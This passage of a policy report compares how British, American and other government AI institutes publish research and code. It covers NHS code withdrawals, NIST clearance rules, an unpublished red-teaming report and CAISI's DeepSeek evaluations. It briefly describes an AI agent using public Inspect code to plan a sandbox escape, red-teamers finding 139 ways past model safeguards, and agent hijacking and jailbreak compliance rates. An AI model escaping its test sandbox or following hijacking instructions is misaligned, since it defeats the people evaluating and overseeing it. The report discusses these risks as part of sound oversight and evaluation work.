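NHS England did not change course after the reply from GDS and DSIT. By mid-May, estimates of the number of closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. In November, Näder (2026) of the Free Software Foundation Europe wrote in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that there was no sign of a reversal. Four NHS-related organisations had lost at least 152 more repositories since the beginning of September, and about a third of their repositories since May. Some of the missing repositories may have moved or become obsolete, so SDLC-8 may not account for all of them.

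Some of the code that disappeared produces health statistics, and without it outsiders can no longer check how the NHS arrived at its figures. Outsiders also need to see the code behind AISI's test scores to check them, which is one of the main reasons for publishing a framework like Inspect.

Much of the withdrawn code is still easy to find. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) reports that a volunteer keeps copies of repositories the British government has deleted. The copies come from several public bodies and are mostly website code and data analysis, with no obvious secrets. By closing its repositories, NHS England has made its code less convenient for honest users but hasn't stopped a determined attacker from getting the earlier versions.

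Public pressure hasn't achieved much either. One petition passed 2,000 signatures within days, but another, on the UK Parliament website, had only 101 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response when someone saved a copy of the page. Eden filed a Freedom of Information Act request for NHS England's internal deliberations. In September, Kimmich and John still described the request as pending, long after the normal deadline of 20 working days.

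They blamed weak enforcement, since GDS can publish standards but NHS England has a good deal of independence in how it runs its technology. Like the 12-week rule for social research, the open-code policy puts pressure on organisations that care about their reputation but can't force reluctant ones to comply.

#### Whether AISI could close Inspect

On the available evidence, Inspect meets much of the minimum standard. It has active maintainers, an automated tool that proposes updates to outdated components, and a record of quick repairs. An AI agent could use the public code to plan an escape from its sandbox, which is the weakest point in the case for keeping Inspect open. This threat is more realistic than an attack through a cookie notice because AISI uses Inspect to test models that are very good at hacking.

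But the models may have already learned the code, and Inspect's many outside users are the people most likely to find a security flaw before an agent does. AISI can also keep the details of its own network private while keeping the framework open, and the kind of threat model GDS asks for would probably support this.

The open-code policy wouldn't reliably stop a future minister or senior official from closing the code, as the NHS case shows. The MIT licence offers better protection because it lets others legally carry on from the last public version. By September 2025 people had made 286 copies of the repository on GitHub, and evaluators such as Apollo and METR depended on the software. To continue it themselves, they would have to replace the maintainers who had been doing most of the work.

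## How the United States and other countries handle publication

American government scientists have stronger formal protection than British ones against political interference with what they publish. CAISI is part of NIST, a measurement laboratory with a long record of technical publishing. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose rules forbid officials from rejecting a research paper because of its policy implications. Even so, NIST left a finished report on AI security unpublished around the change of president in January 2025, and it does not seem to have explained why.

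### How a NIST paper gets approved

NIST's Editorial Review Board must approve a CAISI researcher's manuscript before it goes to a journal. According to NIST, five people typically read it: the group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. They look at whether the data support the conclusions and whether the researcher has stated the uncertainty of the measurements. The researcher can see in NIST's publication system who is reviewing the manuscript and how far along it is.

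*Public Communications* (2008), a Department of Commerce order that is still in force, sets publication rules for NIST. The head of NIST, or a delegate, must approve written material about research, but may not base the decision on "the policy, budget, or management implications of the research". A British minister can refuse to publish for that kind of reason, as the Department for Work and Pensions did with its report on benefits.

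If NIST refuses the paper, the researcher can appeal in writing within 45 days to its senior career employee, who is not a political appointee. The ruling should come within two business days. The order sets no deadline for the original decision, requiring only that it be "timely", whereas the British protocol gives a figure of 12 weeks. If NIST delays a decision without refusing the paper, the researcher may have nothing to appeal.

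The protection also covers only "fundamental research", meaning results that scientists ordinarily publish and share. A paper loses this status if it contains proprietary, classified or legally restricted information, or if it discusses policy, budgets or management. The paper on hijacking would qualify, but a report that used a company's confidential details about an unreleased model would not. PEER (2010), which represents public employees in environmental work, complained that the order gave research only a limited "carve-out". Before 2007, scientists at the department's ocean and weather agency had only been asked to make clear when they were giving personal views.

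### What scientists can say without approval

| What a CAISI researcher wants to do | Who has to agree | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper on a testing method | NIST's head or a delegate | They can't refuse because of policy implications |
| Discuss her research results with a reporter | Nobody, unless she provides written or visual material | She has to stay off policy, and make clear when a conclusion is only her own |
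| Issue a news release about a model | NIST's head and a public affairs office | Press officers may not alter the science |
| Give an official talk on CAISI's plans to an industry group | NIST's head or a delegate | A public affairs office should also see it if the subject is controversial |
| Write about AI policy in her own time | Nobody, but NIST reviews the text first | The review can take no more than 14 days, and looks for restricted material, ethics breaches and any false impression that she speaks for the department |

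The rule on interviews is the biggest difference from Britain, where civil servants need ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media. A NIST scientist who discovered that a chatbot gives hacking advice in reply to poems could explain the result to a journalist the same day, provided she revealed nothing confidential. She couldn't say in her official role that Congress should pass a law about it without prior approval, because NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) told staff to get approval for official statements that might sound like judgements on government policy.

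### Changes since 2025

That 2024 order also required timely clearance and forbade "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression" of data and results. Commerce added a department-wide integrity order on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office.

In May 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". USGS's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy* explains that agencies had to return to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021 until they issued new ones. For NIST this presumably meant its *Scientific Integrity* (2019), which is shorter but also treats the suppression or concealment of valid research as a violation.

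In 2024 a NIST web page described "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark of scientific integrity, along with inclusivity and transparency. By August 2025 NIST had removed that sentence.

The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) confirmed that the department had paused its January order. The replacement, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August 2026. It has no section on publication clearance, and it defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Leaving inconvenient data out of a paper could count as falsification, but withholding the whole paper probably wouldn't. The new order leaves the George W. Bush administration's 2008 rules on public communications unchanged, so they are now the clearest protection that CAISI's researchers have.

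*A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that Trump's order had weakened integrity protections across the federal government. This looks partly right at NIST, where the explicit promises about political influence are weaker but the ban on rejecting papers for policy reasons remains.

NIST has also tried to make its reviews faster. By August 2025 it had streamlined many of its peer-review steps, and it planned to survey staff after a year and search its publication system for where papers get stuck. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the questions, which cover both the old and new policies. If NIST publishes the results, outsiders will know more about its clearance process than they do about AISI's.

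### The red-teaming report

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST ran the exercise with the organisation Humane Intelligence as part of ARIA, its programme for assessing AI risks. The teams found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards.

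WIRED, which broke the story in August 2025, reported that the targets included Meta's Llama language model, a product designed to block attacks on AI systems, and a tool for generating video avatars. The participants also tried NIST's framework for classifying the risks of generative AI and found some of its categories too loosely defined to be useful. That finding may have been the most valuable result, because NIST was encouraging companies to use the framework.

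NIST had the report by the end of Joe Biden's presidency but did not release it. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the date was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. WIRED's anonymous sources said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One of them, who had worked at NIST, said that it had become very difficult to publish papers even under Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

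There is good evidence that NIST didn't publish the report, but weaker evidence about why. The participant helped write it but seems to have inferred the motive from the date. Nobody has produced an instruction to stop the report, and there may not have been one. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and officials who expected trouble could have left the report in a queue. This would be harder to challenge than a refusal. The department gives appeal rights to its employees, but many participants in the exercise worked elsewhere.

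NIST did publish some of the programme's work. In November 2025, ten months into Trump's term, it released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on a separate pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST tested the applications in three scenarios, including a meal planner, through model testing, red teaming and field testing. The report's publication makes a blanket ban on ARIA's work unlikely, but it doesn't replace the missing report.

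Britain's pre-election rules would have been easier on the American researchers, who had no rule to read and no date to wait for. A British researcher with a finished paper in June 2024 could read the restrictions, knew that the vote was on 4 July, and knew which office could grant an exception.

The two delays also have different purposes. The British rules protect an election, but Americans had already voted when the red-teaming report was ready. Holding it back could only protect NIST from its next political leaders or let them decide whether to publish it. An incoming government can reasonably ask to review guidance that will carry its name, but it is much harder to see why it should review a list of chatbot vulnerabilities.

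### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

An older NIST policy, which the agency keeps online but no longer updates, barred its scientists from testing or comparing commercial products except under contract. They had to use codes such as "film A" in tables and keep brand names out of titles. The British institute similarly used colour codes in its May 2024 results. NIST's current guidance is shorter but still rules out evaluating a commercial product unless a formal agreement covers the work.

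CAISI now publishes reports with product names in their titles. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025 in response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. NIST doesn't explain how naming products in titles fits with its editorial guidance. Perhaps a presidential instruction takes precedence over the guidance, or perhaps the guidance only covers scientific manuscripts.

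CAISI compared three versions of DeepSeek's models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It named all seven.

| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
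| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for the American models |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

The security findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, and the differences are too large to be explained by presentation alone. But Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, introduced them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the word "adversary" to the report itself. Whatever they think of DeepSeek, civil servants who want readers to trust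 their measurements have reason to dislike this kind of introduction.

CAISI's second major DeepSeek report, in May 2026, drew more criticism of its methods. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, because its overall ability was close to GPT-5's, released eight months earlier. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

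Some of the detailed objections come from *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), an article on the minor Russian website takoekino.pro, and deserve some caution. It reported that two of the nine benchmarks were private, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was largest on those two. On a private hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. On a public science test, DeepSeek was one percentage point behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Critics may suspect that CAISI picked tests to suit its conclusion. DeepSeek may also have trained on material from the public tests, in which case the private scores are the better guide. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the questions, and they have the same problem with AISI's private tests.

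The other objection was to the price comparison, from which CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive than DeepSeek, leaving only GPT-5.4 mini. Even if this was meant to make American companies look better, CAISI still reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks.

AISI's estimate is hard to reconcile with a widening gap. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Both institutes could be right, because AISI was measuring open models in general and CAISI only Chinese ones, on a different set of tasks. But a politician could quote AISI to argue that China was catching up, or CAISI to argue the opposite.

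The choice of subjects is political in the sense that the President made it. It is also practical, because CAISI can test an open-weight model without any company's permission. The result is still lopsided. CAISI told the public about DeepSeek's security flaws, but OpenAI disclosed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and the joint report on Kimi K3 did not name the American models.

Congress is likely to want more of these reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, compared this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, and called for an American alternative. CAISI's figures would be useful in arguing for one, whether or not they were slanted. CAISI could best counter the suspicion that they are slanted by publishing equally detailed reports on American models, including unflattering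 results.

### Copyright and NIST's software

American law on who owns this work is simpler than British law. Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, works that federal employees create as part of their official duties have no copyright protection in the United States. A CAISI researcher therefore has no American copyright to transfer to a journal, and anyone in the country can reprint her text or reuse her code without the licence that Crown copyright would require.

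The American government can claim copyright abroad, so a British user of NIST's code may still want a licence. Contractors and university co-authors usually own what they write, so a joint paper may be only partly protected by copyright. Section 105 also doesn't require anyone to publish. NIST could keep a program private for years, and the lack of copyright wouldn't give anyone a right to a copy.

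NIST's main open-source tool for testing AI is Dioptra, which it released in its current form in 2024. Users attack a machine learning model in a controlled setting and measure how much worse it performs. They might put misleading examples in the model's training data or slightly alter the images it has to recognise. Dioptra is good for repeating such experiments and comparing defences. It is less suited to long tests of AI agents, for which the American institute has used the British framework Inspect. In January 2025 the institute released a version of AgentDojo, a public test of agent hijacking, that runs on Inspect.

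### Singapore, Japan and Australia

Weeks after the Arlington exercise, Singapore ran a similar one, also with Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, working in English and their own languages. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency in charge, published a report on the results in February 2025 and named the four models tested. The comparison suggests that red-teaming results are not inherently too sensitive to release, although bias is an easier subject for a government than security, and Singapore, unlike the United States, wasn't changing administrations.

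Singapore's AI safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, so its researchers probably follow academic publishing habits more closely than civil servants do. The country's best-known testing software comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a separate body set up by the same government agency as the institute. The foundation's Project Moonshot is an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming for language models, and companies can use it on their own products.

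Japan put its institute inside a government agency for information technology, and several ministries help oversee it. It has mostly published guides, such as one on red-teaming, and in 2025 it released an open-source evaluation tool. Several ministries can agree on a guide much more easily than on a table showing that one company's model did worse than another's, but the public learns less from a guide about the models they use.

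Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department, under a minister, an arrangement similar to Britain's. The institute is too new to have much of a publication record. None of the three countries seems to have published a detailed account of who approves its institute's work, so the best available clue is the legal position of the body that hosts each institute.

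### The international network

The institutes' network began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the British and American institutes, it has dropped "safety" from its name.

The network can't overrule its members, and it doesn't appear to have published a procedure for agreeing joint texts. Each institute presumably needs its own government's approval for a draft, so a text can move only as fast as the most cautious government allows, and any member can block a sentence by refusing to sign. This favours documents about methods, such as the list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems that NIST announced. Listing questions as open lets ten governments publish together before they agree on the answers.

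Joint tests raise fewer problems if the model has open weights. For the network's first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so none of them had to ask a company for permission to show the results to the others. Developers have usually given one or two institutes access to an unreleased model, and the rest can probably see the results only if the developer agrees.

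It is much less clear what members share only with each other. They most likely share results from unreleased models, private test questions and warnings about weaknesses that companies haven't fixed yet. Britain's founding paper of 2023 doesn't specify which countries get what. Sharing test questions would let one institute check another's scores, which outsiders can't do. It would also increase the number of people who could leak the questions, and a government that wanted its own country's models to do well could use the answers to raise their scores.
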